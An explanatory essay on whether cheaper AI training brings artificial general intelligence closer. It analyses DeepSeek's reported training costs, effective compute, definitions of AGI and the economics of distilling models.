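# Does cheaper AI training bring artificial general intelligence closer?

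## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it and spend heavily on training, the computation that produces a model. Occasionally, a developer uses methods researchers already know to train a strong model for far less money than its rivals spent. Some observers then conclude that AGI has come closer, while others answer that only the price has changed.

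The best-known case is that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In December 2024 it released a language model called V3 and reported a training cost of about $6 million. In January 2025 it added R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The stock of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then fell by about 17%. In *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2025) called the company's work an economic revolution that "doesn't directly bring us any closer" to AGI. He thought R1 was no smarter than earlier models, just cheaper to train.

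In TechRadar's *DeepSeek and the coming AI Cambrian explosion*, Ben Goertzel, who heads the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, similarly called DeepSeek's work "a stellar engineering refinement, not a conceptual leap toward AGI." His main example was V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) at any one time. DeepSeek had refined the technique very well, but AI researchers had been using the underlying idea for years.

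### The argument, step by step

Both men were writing short opinion pieces, and neither spelled out every step. In full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A cheaper training run reaches a capability that some model already has.
2. AGI needs capabilities that no model has yet.
3. Making known methods cheaper does not supply those capabilities.
4. So a cheaper training run does not bring AGI closer.

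Both sides agreed that DeepSeek had caught up with existing models but had not passed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, a model OpenAI had already released, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei had a reason to play DeepSeek down because he runs a competitor, but Marcus and Goertzel, who had no such reason, said the same.

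The argument depends mostly on the claim that making known methods cheaper adds nothing new. In the newsletter post *DeepSeek r1 is not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply*, Marcus supported this claim by arguing that R1 still had two old faults of language models, stating falsehoods with confidence and being unreliable. Goertzel argued that models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, lack "grounded compositional abstraction and self-directed reasoning", roughly the ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts and to steer their own thinking. If faults like these come from the design, a model with the same design will have them too, even at a tenth of the price. But the view that they come from the design is a judgment about what the design can do, and neither Marcus nor Goertzel offered a measurement to support it.

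Marcus's word "directly" also leaves a door open, and Goertzel walked through it. Once language models become a cheap commodity, he suggested, investors may look for the next thing and put their money into other designs that could lead to AGI. On that account a saving does bring AGI closer, only by a detour. (Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a decentralized AI platform, and such platforms are among the places where he expects the money to go.)

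The argument also has a logical gap. All its premises can be true of DeepSeek's own run, at DeepSeek's own budget, while a developer with a hundred times the money uses the same techniques to train a model unlike any seen before. The other side argues about whether that would help, and following that debate requires a few technical terms.

### The counterargument and its vocabulary

Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer pays for training compute when it makes the model. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks, uses additional compute each time. Training and inference costs can change independently. Marcus thought R1 was cheap to train but still expensive to run, especially when it "thinks" for a long time, whereas Goertzel put the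 cost of both training and running DeepSeek's models at about a tenth of their competitors'.

A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

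Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. The research group Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", because much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Amodei calls a single such improvement a "compute multiplier". He says every leading company finds them regularly, and that many are equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, some to 2 times and a very few to 10 times.

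Effective compute puts methods and hardware into one number:

E = A × C

Here C is the physical compute used in the training run, A is the efficiency of the current method relative to a reference method, and E is the compute the reference method would have needed for the same result.

Suppose $100 million buys 10²⁵ FLOP. With the reference method, A is 1, so E is also 10²⁵. Now suppose someone finds a method with A = 2. The developer can build the same model with half the compute, for $50 million. Or it can still spend $100 million, which doubles E to 2 × 10²⁵ and produces a model that would have cost $200 million under the old method. On Amodei's illustrative curve, doubling E raises the score from 60% to about 66%, because a doubling adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or roughly 6 points. Reaching 80% on the same budget would take a tenfold multiplier. A large saving can therefore correspond to a fairly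 small gain in capability.

With these terms the counterargument is short:

1. Capability grows with effective compute.
2. A more efficient method buys more effective compute per dollar.
3. Developers spend what they save on stronger models.
4. So a more efficient method brings every higher level of capability closer, AGI included.

Amodei insists that when training gets cheaper, companies keep their budgets and train smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He says people mistakenly picture AI as a product of fixed quality that gets cheaper, like a television. Epoch AI writes that if software progress is fast, leading labs could build AGI with much less compute than today's methods would need, "which could mean building AGI much sooner."

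The formula is a simplification, because A can vary with scale. Epoch AI cites experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An efficiency gain demonstrated on a small model may therefore be larger or smaller on a much bigger one, and nobody knows which until someone trains the bigger model.

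The phrase "AGI included" rests on a bigger assumption, that AGI lies somewhere on the curve and enough effective compute will reach it. Goertzel denies this for the transformer. Amodei accepts it, but he also says that what companies scale up occasionally changes. Until 2023 they mainly scaled up training on internet text. In 2024 they began to add reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and the training process rewards good answers, and scores in mathematics and coding jumped. If AGI needs several more additions of that kind, making the present recipe cheaper will get companies only part of the way there.

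### What counts as AGI

The premise that AGI needs capabilities no model has yet depends on how AGI is defined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test. If they are right under some definition, cheaper training cannot bring AGI in that sense any closer, because it already exists.

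Others have defined AGI more exactly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and practiced forecasters. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale that starts at "minimal AGI" (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, told Big Technology that AGI must have "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all." Tasneem Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) includes his proposed test.

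| Definition | What the system must do | What would settle it | Limit on running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Five times the cost of equivalent human labor |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | It passes a broad set of such tasks, and teams with full access find no weak point after months of searching | None |
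| Hassabis | Show every cognitive ability people have, up to inventing a new theory of physics | It derives general relativity using only knowledge available up to 1911 | None |

These standards are very different. A system that can do what an ordinary office worker does might meet Legg's and fail the other two. A system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at their own jobs could meet LEAP's without having an original idea about gravity.

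None of the three definitions includes the cost of training. LEAP's does cap the cost of inference, which weakens the argument that a lower price changes nothing. A system that can do all the required work but uses $1,000 of compute on a job that a person does for $100 is not AGI under LEAP's definition. If the running cost fell to $500, the system would qualify, although its abilities would be the same. For a forecaster on LEAP's panel, cheaper inference therefore counts directly, while cheaper training counts only if it makes the model cheaper to run or better at the work.

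A forecast date for AGI can't be interpreted without a definition of AGI. Legg, for example, expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI. Definitions can also vary within a single institution. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg, Hassabis and a third director, James Manyika, opened their institute with an essay that defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is Hassabis's standard and not Legg's minimal one. Marcus has long objected to the lower standard. When Legg wrote on social media that AGI was not far off, and defined it by typical human performance, Marcus replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two had discussed in public the year before.

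Even LEAP's wording is slightly inconsistent. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

### Contributing to progress and changing a forecast

"Does this bring AGI closer?" can mean two things. One is whether AGI would come later without the saving. The other is whether someone who already had a date in mind should change it after learning of the saving. People often switch between these meanings.

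Someone saving for a house gets closer to buying it every payday, but only unexpected income, such as a bonus, is a reason to expect to buy it sooner. Similarly, a forecaster who already assumed that training costs would halve this year has no reason to change the expected date of artificial general intelligence when they do. Only a fall beyond what was assumed is a reason to expect it sooner, and if costs didn't fall, that would be a reason to expect it later.

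Amodei's essay separates the two better than most. He wrote that DeepSeek's innovations were genuine, and that any new to American labs would soon be used in much larger training runs to produce better models. That is a contribution, but the releases did not change his expectations for AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", because DeepSeek's costs roughly matched the decline he had always assumed. Researchers outside the labs also regarded such savings as routine. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls efficiency gains "a natural aspect of AI development". RAND and Amodei were both defending American limits on chip exports to China at the time, and it helped their case if DeepSeek had broken no trend, but others can check their claim about the trend against data.

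Marcus and Amodei therefore sound alike on DeepSeek but disagree almost completely. Marcus doubts that the cost saving contributed to progress toward AGI, at least directly, while Amodei thinks it did contribute but was no surprise. Someone who says "this changes nothing about AGI" could mean either position, and the difference matters because evidence about the usual rate of progress is relevant to Amodei's position but has little bearing on Marcus's.

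A saving can also be news without contributing much. If the large labs had privately found the same tricks a year earlier, publishing them adds nothing to the best models, but outsiders learn that the labs were further along than they had thought. Some of the news may also be about who builds AGI rather than when. Amodei saw DeepSeek as new because a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected drop in cost.

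A claim that cheaper training has brought AGI closer, or has not, can be checked in this order:

1. What does the announced cost cover, and what does it leave out?
2. Did the developer find a more efficient method, or copy a stronger model's outputs?
3. Is the saving larger than the usual yearly fall in cost?
4. Does the saved money go into stronger models, or somewhere else?
5. Can known methods reach AGI at all, on the definition in use?
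6. How many months is the saving worth?
7. What do forecasts of AGI's arrival measure, and how far do they deserve trust?
8. Do people want AGI, and what exactly did the surveys ask them?

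## Find out what the announced cost covers

DeepSeek's $6 million figure is the rounded cost of one training run, based on a GPU rental rate that DeepSeek assumed. Commentators have quoted it as the cost of V3, of R1 and of catching up with OpenAI. These are different costs, and DeepSeek's papers give enough detail to distinguish most of them.

### The multiplication

DeepSeek set out the calculation in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and assumed that renting one costs $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster:

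14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

2,664,000 × $2 = $5.328 million

Two much smaller stages followed. Context extension trained the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and post-training taught it to follow instructions and answer questions. In September 2025, DeepSeek added the matching figures for R1 to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
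|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| V3 and R1 together | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

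The R1 rows cover only the reasoning training that DeepSeek added to V3's base model, which had already cost more than $5 million. The added training improved performance a lot for its price. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Some news reports missed this distinction. CTV News reported that DeepSeek's "hit AI model" had cost $294,000 to train, and set that beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about whole models, so the fair comparison for his figure is $5.87 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly added the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

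DeepSeek disclosed the main omission right after giving the $5.576 million figure, which excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes.) R1's published total counts only H800 hours, so it omits DeepSeek's first trials of the method, which ran on a smaller model using A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The V3 total also has no line for training an internal R1-series model, though V3's post-training drew on that model's outputs.

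The figure is believable for the run itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, this averages about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, 23% of the H800's peak for the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek mostly used. That is within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for this kind of training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI. DeepSeek could therefore have finished in the hours it reported without undisclosed chips or extraordinary efficiency. The parameter count is easy to check because DeepSeek released the model, but the token count comes only from the company.

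### What made the run cheap

Mixture of experts probably saved the most compute. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter for every token. V3 splits large parts of the network into many small "experts". For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the eight with the highest scores, while a shared expert handles every token. V3 therefore uses only about 5.5% of its parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb, a model that used all 671 billion parameters would need 18 times the compute. That overstates the saving, because such a model would presumably also be better.

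DeepSeek cites work on mixture-of-experts models from 2017 and 2021, and had already used its own version in V2, the model before V3. V3 added a new way to keep the experts equally busy. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a small adjustment to each expert's score. After each training step, the adjustment goes down if the expert was overloaded and up if it was underused. It affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

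Multi-head latent attention saves memory, mainly when the model is running. To produce each new token, a transformer uses two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it has stored for every earlier token. With long texts, these lists take up a lot of memory. V3 instead stores one short compressed list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. DeepSeek had also introduced this method in V2. In its report, DeepSeek credits the method with efficient inference and the mixture of experts with economical training, so the method explains more about the price of using V3 than about the $5.6 million training cost.

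Low-precision arithmetic reduced the computing time for each operation. Developers commonly store the numbers in training in 16 bits, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, one unusually large number can ruin the accuracy of all the others scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also added up partial results at higher precision and left sensitive parts of the model, including attention, in the original format. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. Researchers had been working on low-precision training since at least 2017, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the 8-bit version works on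 an extremely large model.

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. V3 also had to predict tokens further ahead, a method called multi-token prediction, which let it learn more from each position in the same text. DeepSeek adapted the method from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, making the extra predictions one after another instead of all at once. The parts of the model that make these predictions can be removed after training or kept to speed up the finished model.

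DeepSeek also did a good deal of engineering. The H800 chips used for V3 match Nvidia's H100 in peak speed but have slower connections between them, and spreading experts over many machines creates heavy traffic. Without a fix, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets them do both at once. For R1, it used a reinforcement learning method it had published in 2024. The method samples 16 answers to each question and rewards those that beat the group's average, which takes less compute than the usual approach.

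DeepSeek mostly combined and improved known methods, including several of its own. The new parts were the load balancing, the scheduling and the proof that 8-bit training works at this size.

### Costs that people mix up

Experiments and failed runs usually cost a developer far more than the final training run. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back V3's final run to an earlier checkpoint, so any failures happened during the earlier research, which the announced cost excludes.

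Denain and Wu estimated how much of developers' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) goes to final training runs. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D computing costs. Denain and Wu estimated the compute behind each model the companies had released, converted it to dollars and compared it with those totals. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. For OpenAI in 2024 the figure was 9.6% of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates have wide error bars. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training spending, and leaving out its model family cuts MiniMax's share to about 12%.

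If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.87 million of final runs would imply $26 million to $61 million of R&D compute. This is only an illustration, because the shares cover a year of models at other companies. A follower might also spend less on experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders. MiniMax's high share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share does not.

Staff are an additional cost. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, from just after R1's release, put DeepSeek's engineering staff at 100 to 150. At an assumed $100,000 each, 150 engineers would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the cost of V3's final training run. TechNode (2026) counted almost 300 research and engineering authors on the report for DeepSeek's newest model, V4, so the company has probably grown since.

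The $2 rate assigns each run its share of the hardware cost, but a company with its own cluster pays for it all year. V3's training used the 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At DeepSeek's own rate, keeping them for a full year would cost $36 million. Second Thoughts also repeated an unsubstantiated report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s it could not talk about because of American export controls. If that were true, the company's total spending would be far higher, but the number of GPU-hours in V3's final run would be the same.

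Inference is a separate cost, and the company decides how much of it to pass on to users. You can't infer much about the cost of training from either the inference cost or the price. When R1 came out, customers could use it for about a thirtieth of what OpenAI charged for o1, and many people took this as a sign that it had been cheap to build. But Second Thoughts quotes an investor, Deedy Das, who noted that a comparable Google model cost a seventh as much to use as R1, and Google isn't known for small training budgets.

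The same confusion is possible with newer models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported in August that V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is a large saving for users, but it is on inference, not training. Prices also vary widely between models, even from the same developer. The Decoder listed a million tokens of output at $0.28 for V4-Flash, $3.48 for the larger V4-Pro and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

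Cost figures for V3 and R1 range from under $1 million to hundreds of millions, depending on what they cover. The last row comes from The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

| What is counted | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning training | $0.3 million | DeepSeek |
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Both | $5.9 million | Sum of the two |
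| Both, plus the experiments behind them | $26–61 million | Illustration using the shares from Denain and Wu |
| V3's chips for a full year | $36 million | DeepSeek's chip count and hourly rate |
| The V3 project, by outside estimates | Tens of millions to several hundred million | The Decoder |

The relevant row depends on the claim. For a rich lab that wants to know whether DeepSeek's methods would give it a stronger model, the row to use is the final run, because the lab would repeat that run on a larger scale. A new company would also have to pay for experiments, staff and chips, so it almost certainly couldn't catch up on $6 million.

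### The dispute over the figure

In February 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million on its system "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He thought the company had reported only the cost of the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost", and said, "We don't see any new silver bullet technologies" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*).

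Hassabis was right about the cost, but DeepSeek had said the same thing six weeks earlier. The exaggeration was mostly in the headlines, although DeepSeek encouraged it a little by writing of its "total training costs" one sentence before listing what the total left out. The "silver bullet" remark is also fairly accurate, given how much of V3 came from earlier work. Amodei was more generous and called V3's handling of keys and values and its use of mixture of experts innovative. Hassabis also said that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's models, but "We just don't talk about it very much". Without numbers, nobody outside Google could check that claim.

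Outside estimates of the full cost vary widely. The top of The Decoder's range for V3 is at least ten times the bottom, which suggests that the estimators were counting different things. Second Thoughts reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also concluded that V3's full cost was much higher than the announced one. For R1, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that development after V3 had cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million. The $10 million figure is about 34 times the $294,000 DeepSeek later published, but both could be correct if most of the money went on experiments.

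DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Bloomberg's reporters asked about Hassabis's remarks. That September, it published more detailed figures on R1 and acknowledged the A100 experiments, but did not give a total for the company. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* noted that DeepSeek had never before said it owned A100s, and that industry experts still doubted the cost.

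### What developers disclosed in 2026

The abstract of DeepSeek-V3 gives the GPU-hours for the full training run, but the abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) omits that figure and highlights savings in inference instead. With an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token that the earlier V3.2 needed.

The paper gives enough detail for a rough cost estimate. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its pre-training took about three times V3's compute. At V3's cost per operation, that comes to about $16 million. The real figure could be well above or below this, because DeepSeek changed the design and the training method after V3.

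Other companies have disclosed larger sums in less detail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that sum for the first half of the year, based on the filing for Anthropic's planned stock sale. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both figures are company-wide totals. Anthropic's half-year expense is about 1,600 times the cost of V3's final training run, but that ratio doesn't show how efficiently Anthropic or DeepSeek trains a model. The MiniMax and Z.ai filings are more useful because they separate R&D computing from other costs, and outsiders can match it to particular models.

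### A checklist for cost announcements

1. Does the figure cover a whole model, or only training added to an existing one?
2. Is it money the developer paid, or GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price? If it's the second, redo the multiplication.
3. Does it include experiments, failed runs and unreleased models? If not, the full compute bill may be four to ten times as high.
4. Does it include salaries, and chips the company owns?
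5. Is it a cost of training, a cost of running the model or a price charged to users?
6. Does the rival's figure beside it count the same things?
7. Did the developer rely on another company's model or its outputs, which someone else paid to create?

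## Tell a more efficient method from a copied model

A model can be cheap to train because its developer found a more efficient method, or because the developer copied a model that another company had already paid to develop. The headlines look the same in both cases, but copying a model doesn't by itself produce a stronger one.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Strictly, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies rarely give outsiders access to those, so most people now use the word for training on the teacher's text as well. A developer usually goes through four steps:

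1. Collect questions, for example from mathematics competitions.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning trace (the working it writes out first) if that is visible.
3. Throw out poor examples, such as those with wrong answers.
4. Take an existing base model and train it to predict the teacher's text, token by token.

Copying a model costs little because the student gets a worked solution to every problem, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to find solutions itself, which takes many failed attempts. The student also usually starts from a base model already trained on a lot of language and mathematics. The developer pays for the last step of training and perhaps for using the teacher, but someone else paid to train the teacher and, usually, the base model.

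### Two cheap models from early 2025

*Sky-T1* describes a model of the same name that the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained in January 2025. Weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *s1* with far fewer examples. Both teams started from the same base model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

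| | Sky-T1 | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Teacher | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Training examples | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| Training time | 19 hours on 8 H100 chips | 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips |
| Stated cost | Under $450 | Under $50 |
| AIME 2024: base, student, teacher | 16.7%, 43.3%, 50.0% | 26.7%, 56.7%, 60.0% |
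| GPQA Diamond: base, student, teacher | 45.5%, 56.8%, 52.5% | 49.0%, 59.6%, not tested |

The costs are believable. Sky-T1 used 152 GPU-hours, at about $3 an hour. At that rate, s1's seven GPU-hours would cost about $20, well within the $50 that Gizmodo reported. But those seven hours don't include preparing the data. Muennighoff and colleagues first had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions in their collection, then used three other models to pick the best 1,000. The selection mattered, because a student trained on 1,000 examples picked at random scored only 36.7% on AIME.

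Both teams compared their models with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both students beat it on AIME, a mathematics test, where it scored 40.0% in NovaSky's table and 44.6% in the s1 paper. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, o1-preview scored 73% to 75%, well ahead of both. AIME has only 30 questions, and s1 finished just one question behind its teacher. The two teams' scores for the same base model differ by three questions.

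Part of s1's score came from controlling how long the model reasoned at inference. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct itself. They could also cut it off at a set length. With this control, s1's AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the smooth link between thinking time and accuracy in s1 came mainly from cutting answers short, which makes them worse, rather than from extending them.

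Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that 1,000 examples were enough because the base model had already learned to reason from its pre-training text, and the examples just activated that ability. This fits with the fact that only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions in their training set were correct, so the student was probably learning a way of working more than the answers themselves. If this explanation is right, the cheap step depends on an expensive base model, and a developer without one can't produce a reasoning model for $50.

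### How well students keep up

Later evidence suggests that distillation saves a lot of compute but loses some ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models of different sizes on 800,000 examples from R1:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
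| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, an easier mathematics test, even the 7-billion-parameter student scores within five points of R1, but on the harder tests it trails by more than 20. Someone who saw only the MATH scores would think that copying loses little ability.

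Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability by several times, and by much more for a narrow skill, but it calls the evidence patchy. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation explains at most part of that reduction. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, are often worse at recalling facts.

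### Access and performance

The terms for comparing these savings come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which describes two effects of AI systems needing less data. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer with a given amount of data can reach a higher level.

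Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same idea to money spent on compute. They write performance as a function of investment:

p = f(i)

A better method raises f, so a developer can reach the same performance p with a smaller investment i, or a higher p with the same i. In 2017, for example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. A student with $5 could then train that classifier, which is the access effect, while a company that still had $1,000 could aim for something better, which is the performance effect. If everyone gets the new method, the biggest spenders therefore reach new abilities first and others reach them later.

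Distillation changes the curve differently. It makes every level up to about the teacher's much cheaper, but does little above that. Here is how the common savings compare:

| Saving | Access effect | Performance effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling another company's model | Large, up to about the teacher's level | Little by itself |
| Downloading a model that its developer has published | Large, with no training needed | Little by itself |
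| A better training method, published | Yes | Yes |
| A better training method, kept secret | None until it leaks or others rediscover it | Yes, for its owner |
| Cheaper or faster chips | Yes, for those who can buy them | Yes |
| A method that helps more at larger scale | Smaller | Larger |
| Cheaper inference | More people can use the model | Some, if the developer uses the saving for longer reasoning or more practice in training |

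The same method can widen access to AI and advance the most capable models. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design let it catch up cheaply, and could also help a richer company get further. Calling such a method "only" a way to widen access describes how its first user applied it, not everything it could do.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

People often say that distillation can't produce a model better than its teacher, and there are good reasons to expect this. Training pushes the student to reproduce what the teacher would write, including its mistakes, and a smaller student can store less information. In the AIME results above, every student scored below its teacher. The choice of teacher also seems to matter. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that s1.1, a later version of s1, was trained on R1's reasoning traces instead of Gemini's, and Muennighoff and colleagues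 call it a better model.

The rule applies to plain imitation, but developers can do more than imitate. NovaSky checked QwQ's solutions and discarded the wrong ones, so Sky-T1 learned from more accurate answers than QwQ normally gives. That may be why Sky-T1 scored higher than QwQ on GPQA Diamond, 56.8% to 52.5%. The result is weak evidence, though, because the gap is eight or nine questions and the s1 paper lists a higher score for QwQ, 54.5%.

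Reinforcement learning is a more important exception. After distilling, a developer can let the student practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether it resembles the teacher's, so the teacher's level no longer sets the limit. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly through this kind of practice without a teacher's examples, although that doesn't prove a distilled student would overtake its teacher. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, expects followers will still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning, because distillation alone rarely produces reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

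Using several teachers could also help. If one is best at mathematics and another at programming, a student that learns from both might be better overall than either, without beating either at its best subject. Users would benefit, but the student would have no ability that earlier models lacked.

A student model can therefore surpass its teacher, but that requires new work, which the developer has to pay for.

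### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained of campaigns to copy their models through distillation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said Chinese labs had held 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House made a similar accusation in April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last.

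In an April analysis, Epoch AI asked whether such copying lets a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up, and compared three strategies. The first, inventing better methods, favors the leaders if anything, because experiments take a lot of compute. The second, copying the leaders' methods without using their models, works. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months and without its full details. But the leaders can copy methods too, and they keep improving their own. The third, distillation, looked the most useful, though probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI concluded that only inventing better methods gives a follower a real chance of overtaking the leaders.

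The record since then fits that fairly well. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have stayed close behind the best closed models without passing them. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 they lagged by four months on average, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

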